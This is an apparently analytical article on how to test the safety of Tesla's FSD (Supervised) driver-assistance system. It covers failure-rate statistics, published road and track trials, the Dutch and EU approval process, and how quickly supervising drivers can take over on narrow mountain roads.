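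Lickskillet Road suggests two more test cases: a pedestrian partly hidden by cyclists, this time using a dummy in the car's path, and a slow group of cyclists on a climb with one straight long enough for passing. For Mangart, a commenter quoted by NDTV proposed what may be the best test of all, in which two Teslas running FSD meet on the same narrow stretch. If both use the same software, they could each wait for the other or both reverse at once, and a clip with a human driving the other car cannot show whether they would.

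Results from situations chosen because a car failed there need to be reported separately. A tester will find more failures in these situations than an owner meets on an average drive, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the car fails. They can show whether a new version has fixed a known fault.

### An enthusiast's repeated tests

Some enthusiasts don't just film a drive but repeatedly put obstacles in the car's way. In *Tesla's FSD Is Put to the Ultimate Test*, Richman describes a November 2026 series by the YouTube channel Dirty Tesla. In one test, a car ahead of the Tesla swerved aside to reveal a child mannequin, and the host reported that the Tesla dodged it cleanly over several runs. The team then used a chair. In a run with a tight gap, the Tesla touched the chair, and the host tried to brake but was too late. The Tesla avoided the chair in a later run set up for 50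 mph (80 km/h).

Objects falling from a trailer caused more trouble. The car nearly hit a dog prop while it was still moving, ran into cones on two attempts, and avoided the first tire by a smaller margin than the host wanted. He took over during later tire runs.

These tests are better evidence than a single drive. The team repeated some runs, varied the obstacle, and showed failures as well as successes, and the host described when he used the pedals. The car avoided stationary objects more reliably than moving ones, which is useful to know for anyone worried about falling rocks. One run could not have shown this.

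The test still falls short of a structured trial because the team changed the obstacle, speed and gap between runs, without stating how many runs it did for each. The host's use of the accelerator could also affect the result. He held it down during some approaches and let go shortly before the obstacle, so releasing it slightly late could make the car hit something it would otherwise have avoided. On the last tire run, the group joked that FSD had made the move, but the host said, "No, it was me." Without his correction, a viewer counting successes would have credited the software with a maneuver the host had made.

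Small sets of repeats can also mislead. Formacar's *Watch Tesla FSD avoid road obstacles in a meticulous real-world test* describes an older series of tests at 40 km/h in which the car plotted a path around a piece of cardboard box but did not steer along it. On the second attempt, it avoided the same box. Two people who had each filmed a different attempt would have reached opposite conclusions.

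### How many clean runs

If a car fails on a proportion p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A car with a failure probability above this limit would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing all the runs without a failure. The last column of the table shows how many failures each limit would mean for someone who drives the road twice a day.

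| Clean runs, no failures | Upper limit on failure probability | Failures this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Nearly every drive |
| 10 | 26% | One every two days |
| 59 | 5% | One every ten days |
| 299 | 1% | One every fifty days |

After ten clean runs, the car may well be excellent, but ten runs are too few to distinguish an excellent car from one that fails on one drive in five, so the limit is not an estimate of how bad the car is. If Dirty Tesla's "several" mannequin runs were five, for example, the limit would be 45 percent. From about 30 runs upwards, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit as the full calculation.

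The formula works only if the tester sets the number of runs in advance and counts all of them. Suppose a team attributes a failure on run 40 to a pothole and starts again from zero. If it keeps restarting after failures, it will eventually reach 59 clean runs, even with a car that fails more than 5 percent of the time. If the team planned in advance to allow one failure, it would need 93 runs to establish the same 5 percent limit.

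Similar arithmetic gives a lower limit when every run fails. In *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees*, Williams reports on an owner whose car, running the FSD version for Tesla's older computer, did not slow down for a fallen tree at night. The owner stopped the car himself, then tried the same spot three more times, and it failed each time. The original failure should not count towards the rate, because it was the reason for the test. The three repeat failures still put the failure probability at that tree above 37 percent (0.05^(1/3)). Three clean runs would have been much weaker evidence that a car was safe.

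Pass-or-fail counts also discard much of the information from each run. Suppose two cars each complete ten clean runs on a ledge. One never comes closer than 0.7 metres to the edge, while the other comes within 5 centimetres on two of its runs. Both have the same 26 percent upper limit on failure probability, but the measured distances are enough to rank the first car above the second. Estimating a failure probability from those distances is harder, because it requires an assumption about how often even smaller distances would occur, and ten runs provide little evidence about that.

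### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers did in 2013. That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With C for the confidence and R for the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the number of miles is

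n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is 0.95 and R is 0.9999999891, which gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. If they were 20 percent safer, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, such as simulation and tests of particular situations.

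Peter Bishop, an engineer at the safety consultancy Adelard, replied within days that testers should count crashes instead of deaths. In a mailing-list message, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (Bishop, 2016), he argued that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from killing anyone when cars become driverless. Using RAND's graph, he estimated that this would take about 1 million miles of testing, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Kalra and Paddock give 1.6 million miles for reported crashes.

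Bishop's proposal makes testing practical, and it works well if the new crashes are about as severe as the old ones. On a mountain road, they may be worse. A system that prevents many scrapes in car parks but occasionally runs wide above a drop could have fewer crashes than a human driver but more deaths.

Another reply is that testers rarely start with no evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines road miles with what an assessor already believes. Suppose earlier evidence makes the assessor 90 percent confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. For the other 10 percent, the method assumes the worst case, in which the car is only just worse than human drivers and testing is therefore unlikely to reveal it.

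A car like that would have a 47 percent chance of covering 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's distance, without a death, while the very safe car would almost certainly manage it. A record of 69 million miles without a death therefore raises the odds in favour of the safe car from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1, or 95 percent. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence in the safe car needs 476 million such miles, well over RAND's figure, to reach the same 95 percent.

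The saving depends on whether the assessor has a good reason for the 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can check by conventional methods. An outsider with a few films of a Tesla on gravel has no comparable basis for confidence. The method is more useful for modest claims. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that a system fails less than once per 10,000 miles needs under 1,000 failure-free miles to show that it fails less than once per 1,000. RAND's formula requires two to three times as many.

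Tesla's 1.7 million customers could now reach RAND's total of 275 million miles by driving about 160 miles each with the system on. But those drivers are supervising, so their miles test the software and the driver together, whereas RAND's calculation was for fully driverless cars. Most of their miles are also on ordinary roads. If 1 percent were on hazardous roads, they would have to drive 27.5 billion miles to collect 275 million hazardous ones.

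### Repeats on the same road

All these formulas assume that runs or miles are independent, which Zhao and colleagues admit may not be true. Runs on the same road tend to give the same result. The car missed the fallen tree on all four runs, and a car that takes a bend well will probably take it well again an hour later. Another run on a road that has already been tested many times therefore adds less evidence than a run on a new road.

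Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If a tester makes m runs on each road, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same road, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. A correlation of 0 means that the road makes no difference, and 1 means that every run on a road ends the same way. With 20 runs on each of three roads and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so 60 runs shrink to about 12.

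| 60 clean runs | Worth in independent runs | Upper limit on failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 60 roads, once each | 60 | 5% |
| 30 roads, twice each | 50 | 6% |
| 3 roads, 20 times each | 12 | 22% |
| 1 road, 60 times | 5 | About 45% |

More repeats on the same three roads hardly help. With this correlation, even a million runs there would give no more evidence than 15 independent runs. Driving 30 roads twice each requires more travel than driving three roads 20 times each, but gives about four times as much evidence.

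The correlation of 0.2 is only an example. A tester cannot estimate the true value from a perfect record, because when every run succeeds, the results don't show how much the outcome depends on the road. The correction is also approximate for so few roads. It is safer to plan tests on many roads than to argue afterwards that the correlation was low.

Repeated runs on one road are better evidence about that road than about roads in general. For a resident of Lickskillet Road, 60 runs there count as nearly 60 independent runs if they cover both directions and the seasons and times of day in which the resident drives. Sixty runs on one dry afternoon would still count as little more than one.

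### After a software update

A maker can change a car's software between runs. According to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ tried to drive owner into a lake* (2026), Tesla had released the version that turned onto the boat ramp only a few weeks before the incident. Tesla gave it no new release notes and described it as a polished form of the previous version. An outsider could not tell whether the fault was new or whether a later version had removed it.

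In an earlier Dirty Tesla test that InsideEVs covered, a Cybertruck running FSD failed to detect a mannequin and would have driven over it if the driver had not intervened. In 2026, the channel's test car avoided a mannequin in several runs. The software has probably improved, but the vehicle and the setup may account for part of the difference. Either way, the Cybertruck's results would be a poor guide to how the newer car performs.

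Restarting the count at every update is strict but wasteful when little has changed, so Zhao and colleagues calculated how far miles driven by an old version can count towards a new one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. It needs about 19 million if the assessor is 99 percent sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80 percent sure.

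Oddly, the last figure is more than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor started with strong direct evidence that the old version was very safe, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If there is equally good direct evidence for the new version, the assessor should use it.

The same calculation applies when a car moves to a different place, such as from highways to gravel. Few people could be 99 percent sure that a system is as safe on a mountain track as on the highways where it collected most of its miles. Highway miles should therefore count for little on the track, even when the software is identical.

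A practical compromise for road tests is to rerun a fixed part of the programme after each update, including every case that has failed before. A clean result shows that the known faults have not come back but doesn't rule out new ones, so testers should still state which version the published failure limit came from.

### Why rare roads need their own sample

An overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate on rare, hazardous roads. Suppose that 1 percent of driving is on hazardous roads, where a system fails once per 100 kilometres, and that it fails once per 10,000 kilometres everywhere else. In 10,000 kilometres of driving, the car would cover 100 kilometres on hazardous roads, with one failure on average, and 9,900 on ordinary roads, with 0.99 failures. Hazardous roads would therefore account for about half the failures, yet the overall rate would be about one failure per 5,000 kilometres,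 a fiftieth of the rate on hazardous roads.

A tester who drives only typical routes will probably miss failures that happen on hazardous roads. In 1,000 kilometres of typical driving, only 10 are on hazardous roads, and there is a 90 percent chance that nothing goes wrong on them. A tester who drives half the distance on hazardous roads instead will probably see about five failures there, and the chance of seeing none is below 1 percent. The tester can then calculate an overall failure rate by weighting the rate on each type of road by its share of normal traffic.

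That share varies between owners. Someone who lives up a gravel track and does 30 percent of their driving on hazardous roads would have a failure about every 330 kilometres, 15 times as often as the average owner. Published averages are of little use to this person, who needs the failure rate for each type of road.

To show that a system fails less than once per 100 kilometres on hazardous roads, a tester needs to drive about 300 kilometres on them without a failure. Collecting those 300 kilometres through typical driving would take 30,000 kilometres. Driving 300 kilometres on dry gravel would not cover one-lane passes or fog, which each need their own sample. AMCI Testing (2026), an automotive research firm, separated conditions in this way when it drove FSD for more than 1,000 miles in fair weather and left rain and fog to a later phase.

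Tesla has data from far more driving, but its categories are too coarse to answer the question. Its *Article 39* dashboard divides the fleet's driving into highways, arterial roads, urban collector roads and local access roads. Tesla says it cannot currently divide fleet-wide data directly by weather, road surface, light or the complexity of the situation. A steep gravel track would presumably count as a local access road, along with many quiet, paved streets.

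## Structured trials and their findings

In a structured trial, the tester chooses the roads, runs, measures and failure criteria in advance and reports every run. Few published trials of driver assistance do all of this, but several come close enough to answer questions that a filmed drive cannot. The trials vary in how much the tester controls, and the most controlled ones are often the least like driving on a mountain road.

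| Kind of trial | What the tester controls | What is missing | Unmarked or hazardous roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | Speed, gaps, obstacles and number of repeats | Ordinary traffic and a variety of roads | Possible, but the tester has to find or build them |
| Simulation | Everything, including crashes | Real tyres and cameras, and usually the maker's software | Common in research on new software |
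| Instrumented public road | The route and the tester's own cars | Anything too dangerous to stage in traffic | Rare |
| Approval test | Scenarios and pass marks, with access to the maker's data | Published results | Undisclosed in the Dutch approval of FSD (Supervised) |
| Consumer rating | The same staged tests for every model | Long drives and unusual roads | Usually no more than a road edge |

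Outsiders can rarely test a commercial system in simulation, because makers don't release their software. Nyberg and colleagues, for example, tested research planners on a simulated crest. Their results are good evidence of how a car can come to drive too fast for the stretch of road in view, but not of whether any car on sale does so.

Consumer ratings make it easy to compare models. Euro NCAP's road-edge test comes closest to an unmarked road, but it involves only a brief correction near the edge, so a car could pass it without being able to follow a gravel track. The American insurers' institute IIHS instead rates the safeguards that keep drivers attentive. A Chinese trial in 2025 put 36 cars through staged highway hazards, and carmakers objected to it. In tests of this kind, a small difference in speed or distance can determine whether a car crashes, so a fair comparison requires recording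 both for every run.

### Lane changes in live traffic

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has twice measured assisted lane changes on open motorways without relying on manufacturers' data. In an assisted lane change, the driver typically requests the manoeuvre and the system steers into the next lane. Both trials used well-marked roads, but they are good models for a trial on a narrow road, where the tester also has to measure the gap between two moving cars.

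The researchers compared the gap to the car behind with a minimum distance from UN rules:

s = (u − v)t + (u − v)² / (2a) + v × 1 second

Here v is the speed of the car changing lanes, u is the speed of the car coming up behind in the new lane, t is the rear driver's reaction time, and a is the rear car's deceleration, 3 m/s². The first two terms are the distance the rear car gains while its driver reacts and slows to the same speed. The last term adds a one-second gap between the cars.

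UN Regulation 79, the older rule on steering equipment, uses a reaction time of 0.4 seconds. UN Regulation 171, the newer rule for driver assistance, uses 1.4 seconds. If a car travelling at 100 km/h moves in front of one travelling at 130 km/h, the minimum distance between them is 43 metres under the older rule and 51 metres under the newer one.

The first trial, reported in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025), used six cars on a four-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville for a week in autumn 2024. Each car carried accurate positioning equipment, three cameras, a safety driver and a passenger who took notes. In some runs, one test car changed lanes close in front of another. The team identified 692 lane changes, both manual and assisted. In 161 of them, another test car was less than 100 metres behind in the new lane.

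Each system changed lanes in almost the same way every time, while human drivers varied much more. One system took about 5 seconds, and the others took 7 or more. The researchers had enough data to assess the safety margins of three cars. All three sometimes began a lane change with less room than UN Regulation 171 requires, and so did the human drivers. The cars were American models, which don't have to meet that rule.

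One assisted lane change was much worse than the rest. The car cut in so sharply that the driver behind braked harder than 3 m/s², and people in the cars involved judged the situation unsafe. The team did not try to repeat it on a public road. Mattas and colleagues argue that owners probably experience similar cut-ins, because the system behaves so consistently. That is plausible, but one event is not enough to estimate how often they happen. A mountain trial would have the same problem, because the runs most worth repeating may be too dangerous to repeat except on a closed road.

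In the second trial, reported in *Beyond the Proving Ground*, Cellina, Kriston and colleagues (2026) tested a European car with type approval, the official permission a model needs before sale. They drove three cars along the A31 motorway in France in March 2026. A support car used adaptive cruise control to follow the test car at a fixed distance. A third car, with a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) on its roof, approached at a higher speed in the next lane. When it drew level with the support car, the test car's driver switched on the indicator to start the lane change. The support car marked the intended gap and kept other traffic out of the way.

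Cellina and colleagues started 27 lane changes at various speeds and gaps. The system completed 18 and suppressed 9. The LiDAR measured the gap in 15 of the completed lane changes, and in 6 of these the gap to the other car was smaller than Regulation 79 allows when the test car crossed the lane line. Those six are 33 percent of all completed lane changes, which is the figure the team reported, and 40 percent of the measured ones. After allowing for measurement error, the team could be 99 percent confident that three of the six were too close.

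The testers did not find any of the six dangerous. The two cars were travelling at similar speeds each time, so the driver behind had little need to brake. The team deliberately chose gaps near the legal limit, so the 40 percent rate does not reflect everyday driving.

More importantly, an approved car broke the rule. Cellina and colleagues explain that the approval procedure requires only one test of whether the system abandons an unsafe lane change, on a proving ground and below 100 km/h. Their own runs covered speeds from 100 to 130 km/h. A car can therefore pass the official test and still break the rule at normal motorway speeds. They tested only one car, so other models may do better.

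Satellite positioning accurate to centimetres worked for both cars at once in only 2.3 percent of the trial's recordings, even on a motorway. Rock walls and trees on mountain roads would probably make it less reliable still. The LiDAR was available far more often, but its position error had a standard deviation of 0.83 metres. That is acceptable for measuring a 30-metre gap between two cars, but useless when a wheel is 0.3 metres from the road edge. A mountain trial would therefore need a second instrument to measure the distance to the edge.

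### Speed limits in Brussels

Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested FSD (Supervised) for about 400 kilometres between 20 and 22 July 2026. The Brussels Times reports that the car broke the speed limit on 55 percent of the tested stretches in 30 km/h zones. On those stretches it averaged 44 km/h, and more when traffic flowed freely. A car's braking distance at 44 km/h is more than twice its braking distance at 30 km/h.

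The 55 percent figure is less precise than it looks. If the group tested 29 such stretches, for example, and the car broke the limit on 16, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 38 to 72 percent. Even 38 percent would be far too high for a system that is supposed to obey the limit.

*Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how the screen showed that the system had recognised a 30 km/h sign but then often displayed 50 km/h as the limit. A driver who trusted the display would have had no reason to slow down. A similar fault could be serious on a mountain road if the system recognised a low limit before a sharp bend but then followed a higher one.

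The group also filmed the car trying to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids it. The car otherwise drove cautiously and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way before it had to. These findings are compatible because a car can leave a cyclist plenty of room while overtaking illegally.

Johanna.be is an advocacy group, and it may have chosen streets where it expected problems. But anyone with a GPS receiver can check whether a car is doing 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, so the group's interest in the result matters less than it would if it were judging how courteously the car drove. The greater limitation is that the group tested one urban area for less than two full days, so the results are weak evidence about gravel roads or mountain passes.

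The group sent its findings to the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, and to the Flemish transport ministry, and asked both to reconsider their approvals. Ministry spokesperson Xavier Lesenne replied that FSD is a learning system that adapts over time and that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible". He added that Tesla's data shows significant potential for preventing accidents. Neither Tesla nor the RDW responded to Reuters.

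Tesla published a study in September concluding that its cars don't speed excessively and keep pace with surrounding traffic. Its *Article 39* dashboard contains an analysis of this kind, based on 708 randomly chosen moments when a European test car was exceeding the limit the system had determined. Tesla left out the slowest cases and found that in 98 percent of the remaining 680, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it.

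Both findings can be correct. If everyone drives at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, a Tesla that does the same is keeping pace with traffic while exceeding the speed limit. Tesla also included only moments when another vehicle was ahead or behind, travelling in the same direction. Its analysis therefore excludes empty roads, where no other car slows the Tesla down, and many mountain roads are empty most of the time.

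A later compromise addresses part of the problem by limiting the speed offset, which lets the driver set the car to exceed the posted limit by a chosen percentage. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that after talks with Germany, Tesla cut the maximum offset from 50 to 10 percent. In a 30 km/h zone, this would allow 33 km/h. But if the system wrongly uses a limit of 50 km/h, a 10 percent offset still allows 55 km/h, assuming the software calculates it from the limit it has adopted.

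A longer trial in Australia, described in an account published by the University of Queensland (2026), found another problem with speed limits. Over 100 days of driving with FSD, the testers had to intervene more than 90 percent of the time where a limit applied only at certain hours, as in school zones. The car did once slow down for a school zone, but in the evening, long after school hours. It also weaved from side to side almost every time it approached a small bridge that one of the testers had barely noticed before.

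### Tesla's fixed routes in six cities

Tesla ran the largest structured trial with published results, as part of its application for European approval. From June to November 2025, its trained drivers repeatedly drove fixed routes of about 28 to 57 kilometres in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Tesla says it had not trained the software on these routes. Each junction, crossing or other listed feature counted as a separate test, and the car failed if the driver had to take over for safety or to prevent a traffic violation.

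The car passed more than 99 percent of over 230,000 tests, and Tesla reports no safety-critical events. However, a single run contained hundreds of tests. Tesla's table lists 611 runs covering about 22,900 kilometres, and its failures add up to 2,267, or nearly four per run and one every 10 kilometres. The number of takeovers may be lower, because a junction with traffic lights and a crossing can count as several tests, or higher, because Tesla did not count takeovers outside the listed features.

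Local problems are also hard to see in the averages. During the day, the car failed 26 of 620 highway-exit tests. All 26 failures were in one group of 113 tests, apparently from a single city. The car passed all 507 tests in the other five groups.

Results for school zones and bridges were much better than in Queensland. The car passed 649 of 652 school-zone tests and 1,286 of 1,298 bridge tests. European school zones may have simpler signs, and the software version was probably different. The counts in Tesla's tables also rise in steps that suggest the car crossed only about nine bridges, each many times, so the results don't rule out weaving on other bridges.

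Tesla's most interesting scenario for hazardous roads is the dike road, which it describes as a narrow, elevated road with limited visibility where the car has to negotiate with other traffic. This could also describe a mountain road, but the results table has no row for dike roads. Tesla may have counted them under another heading, such as road narrowings, where the car passed 2,262 of 2,282 tests, but that heading could also cover short bottlenecks in city streets.

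Tesla says the routes are not meant to be statistically representative of the conditions the system is designed for. They are most useful for finding faults and comparing successive software versions.

### What the Dutch approval required

The RDW approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026. The main rule it applied, UN Regulation 171, covers Level 2 systems that can make complicated manoeuvres, and assesses steering and speed control together. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that the assessment took 18 months and covered more than 400 requirements. Dutch drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before switching the system on.

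Tesla's system did not fit the regulation in several respects. Article 39 of the European approval law provides a way round this for new technology if the maker shows that it is at least as safe. On its dashboard, Tesla asks for five exemptions, which would allow the system to:

1. start manoeuvres by itself on highways, without asking the driver to hold the wheel
2. do the same on all other roads
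3. start a manoeuvre even if the car has just warned the driver to pay attention
4. exceed the limit on sideways acceleration
5. exceed the speed limit it has detected, to suit the surrounding traffic.

The second and fourth exemptions matter most on a winding rural road. The rule limits sideways acceleration to 3 m/s², and the fourth exemption would let a car take a tight hairpin slightly faster than that limit allows. Tesla argues that the system rarely needs this exemption, because it reaches the limit 55 to 75 percent less often than people driving Teslas themselves.

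Tesla's main evidence of safety is crash data from American owners. In 2025, cars with FSD engaged had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The reduction was smallest on local access roads, which presumably include gravel tracks. On those roads, the American FSD rate was 0.60 major collisions per million miles and the rate for manually driven Teslas in Europe was 0.62, and Tesla's own analysis found no significant difference. These figures compare groups of drivers on different trips, so they cannot show what the software caused.

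Tesla also drove nearly a million miles in Europe with FSD engaged and reports no collisions caused by the system. Only about 60,000 of those miles were on local access roads, far too few to establish how safe the system is there. A record that short can rule out only rates above one collision per 20,000 miles, whereas Europeans driving Teslas manually have about one major collision per 1.6 million miles on such roads.

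### The regulator's case

The RDW, which has had more access to the system than any outside critic, says it did not rely on Tesla's figures. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs and tested for over 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather. They also checked how Tesla had collected its data, and the RDW's data experts reviewed the statistical analysis.

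In its April announcement, the RDW adds that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. This is a fair answer to critics who cite American failures, which the European version may not share. But it also weakens Tesla's case, which depends heavily on the crash record of American cars.

By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". The authority doesn't explain what it means by "relevant". At the rate Tesla reports for manually driven cars in Europe, there would have been about four major collisions and 13 minor ones over that distance. If "relevant" covers every major collision, the absence of any is fairly good evidence that the system and its drivers are safer together than drivers alone. If it covers only crashes that the authority blames on the software, the record is much weaker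 evidence. The figure also doesn't separate motorways from narrow rural roads.

The authority's own safety claim has become more cautious. In April it called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, but in June it called it "at least as safe". Both times it cited the car's strict monitoring of the driver. For now, Tesla must report on the system every month instead of every year, and the RDW can impose measures if a problem emerges.

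### The critics' case

Much of the criticism concerns secrecy. Tesla has published its dashboard, but according to Popa, the RDW's assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested this in 2024. The RDW replies that makers share commercially sensitive information during an approval, so it cannot always give details. This is a reasonable ground for withholding software designs, but a weaker one for withholding which kinds of road it tested and how often its testers had to take over. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 1,000 test runs took place on an unmarked road.

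The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation in Brussels, objects to how the wider decision is being made. In April it warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could soon allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads.

Some national authorities have had more specific doubts. newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026) reports that Swedish officials were "quite surprised" to learn that the system could exceed posted speed limits. Finnish officials questioned whether hands-free driving was wise on icy roads with an 80 km/h limit. Officials in both countries argued that Tesla had trained the software mostly on Californian roads, which are wider and rarely icy. According to its dashboard, Tesla also recorded about 3.1 million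 kilometres of manual driving in Europe to train and validate the software, which partly answers this objection.

Popa writes that the five countries that first followed the Netherlands did so without testing anything themselves, but Tesla did run tests in Belgium. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Belgium's Tesla FSD tests surpass 2,000 km, testing fleet adds more units* that Tesla planned 5,000 kilometres of test drives there to identify differences between Flemish and Dutch roads. Tesla finished the drives in early June, but they were not independent because it drove the cars itself. A few weeks later, Johanna.be found in only 400 kilometres of driving that the car often used the wrong speed limit.

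### The European vote

Member states could decide on 15 December 2026 whether to approve Tesla's assisted-driving system for the whole European Union. Two earlier meetings ended without a vote, but CNA's *EU may vote on authorising Tesla assisted-driving system at Dec 15 meeting* notes that the draft agenda mentions a "possible vote" for the first time. In late November, TechCentral.ie reported that Germany would support approval, but that France would not authorise the system as it stood because of concerns about speeding and driver attention.

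Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla's Autopilot* reports that France also began testing two cars in September to see how they perform on French roads and to check the data from Tesla and the Netherlands. The French transport minister said the results should be ready before the vote. If France publishes the routes and driver takeovers, this could be the most useful trial of the European version for outsiders, because the national authority running it had not already approved the system.

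According to the Danish road authority, if the system is rejected, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and countries would have to withdraw the approvals they based on it. If it is accepted, it would become legal throughout the EU, including on Alpine passes, even if no one had published a test of it there.

### Roads that these trials leave out

Tesla says on a support page that owners can use FSD (Supervised) on "any type of roadway". The trials above produced no published results for gravel roads, unmarked roads or mountain passes. López and colleagues came closest with their trial on winding roads near Valencia, but those roads had good markings.

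These trials therefore lack several basic measurements for cars on sale. They contain no figures on how close the wheels come to an unpainted edge, or whether the car slows enough before a blind bend to stop within the visible distance. They don't compare climbing a steep gravel road with descending it. They also don't show what the system does when it meets another car on a one-lane road and the other driver refuses to reverse. The RDW may have tested some of this privately.

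The A31 method would work for the last of these with few changes. On a closed one-lane road, the car with the LiDAR would approach from the opposite direction, its driver instructed to stop at a fixed distance from the other car. The testers could begin on a track with a flat verge, where a mistake is unlikely to do harm, and move to a road with a drop only after the car being tested had kept away from the edge in every run.

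## Whether a supervising driver can take over in time

Takeover time is the time from a warning, or from the first visible sign of a failure, until the driver has effective control of the car. The test drivers in the lane-change trials in Tennessee and France knew which manoeuvre was coming, but an owner on a mountain road gets no such notice. The car may steer well round two hundred bends and run wide on the next one. On a narrow road, even an attentive driver may not correct it before a wheel leaves the road.

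### From looking to steering

To take over, a driver has to look at the road, notice that something is wrong, understand that the car won't deal with it, decide what to do, and do it.

| Step | What can go wrong | Example on a narrow mountain road |
|---|---|---|
| Look | The driver is looking at a phone or the car's screen | The wheel is almost at the edge when the driver looks up |
| Notice | The driver faces the road but misses the problem | A slow drift looks like normal steering into a bend |
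| Understand | The driver sees the hazard but expects the car to react | The car has avoided every fallen rock so far |
| Decide | The driver hesitates between braking and steering | A van is coming and there is no room to go round it |
| Act | The driver's hands are far from the wheel, or the correction is wrong | A sharp turn of the wheel makes the car slide on gravel |

Drivers can fail to notice a hazard even when supervising is their job. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the backup driver was watching television on her phone, according to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*. Drivers who are watching the road can also miss hazards. One FSD user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* saw an object in the road only when a passenger pointed it out. Drivers who do respond may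 not do enough. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision.

The steps can overlap, because a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. But a delay in an early step usually delays everything after it.

### How soon the wheel reaches the edge

Suppose a car is travelling on a narrow road at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with 0.6 metres between its outer wheel and the edge. A steering error points it 3 degrees towards the edge. Its sideways speed is 10 × sin 3°, or 0.52 metres per second, so the wheel leaves the road in just under 1.2 seconds.

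At the same sideways speed, the driver has much more time on a motorway with 0.9 metres between the wheel and the line and a 3-metre shoulder beyond it. The wheel crosses the line after 1.7 seconds but takes about 7.5 seconds to reach the far side of the shoulder. The shoulder helps only if the car drifts towards it. If the car drifts towards a truck in the next lane, the driver has little more time than on the narrow road.

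A bend can leave even less time. If the car fails to turn and goes straight on, the time until it has moved a distance d away from its proper path is approximately

t = √(2dR) / v

where R is the radius of the bend and v is the speed. On a hairpin with a radius of 30 metres, at 10 metres per second and with 0.6 metres to spare, this gives 0.6 seconds. The car moves only 15 centimetres off its path in the first half of that time, which a driver could easily mistake for normal steering. Halving the speed doubles the time to 1.2 seconds.

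Drivers can't use all of this time to react, because the car also needs time to turn back. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) allows half a second for this in its predictions, so the driver in the first example would have to start steering within about 0.65 seconds.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds across all experimental conditions and 2.14 seconds for Level 2 systems. In 2.14 seconds, the car on the narrow road would move 1.1 metres sideways, putting its wheel half a metre past the edge.

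That comparison is somewhat unfair, because drivers react faster when they have less time. They took an average of 3.95 seconds in low-urgency situations and 2.25 seconds in high-urgency ones. The meta-analysis also left out studies that required participants to keep a hand on the wheel, and drivers who do so may well respond sooner.

In other ways, the averages are too favourable. The researchers measured the time until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button, which may be well before the driver has the car under control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button after a warning, and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. Nearly all the studies in the meta-analysis used simulators, and only five used a real car. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual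 driving*, add that participants knew they were in an experiment, and that averages don't show the slow drivers who are most likely to crash.

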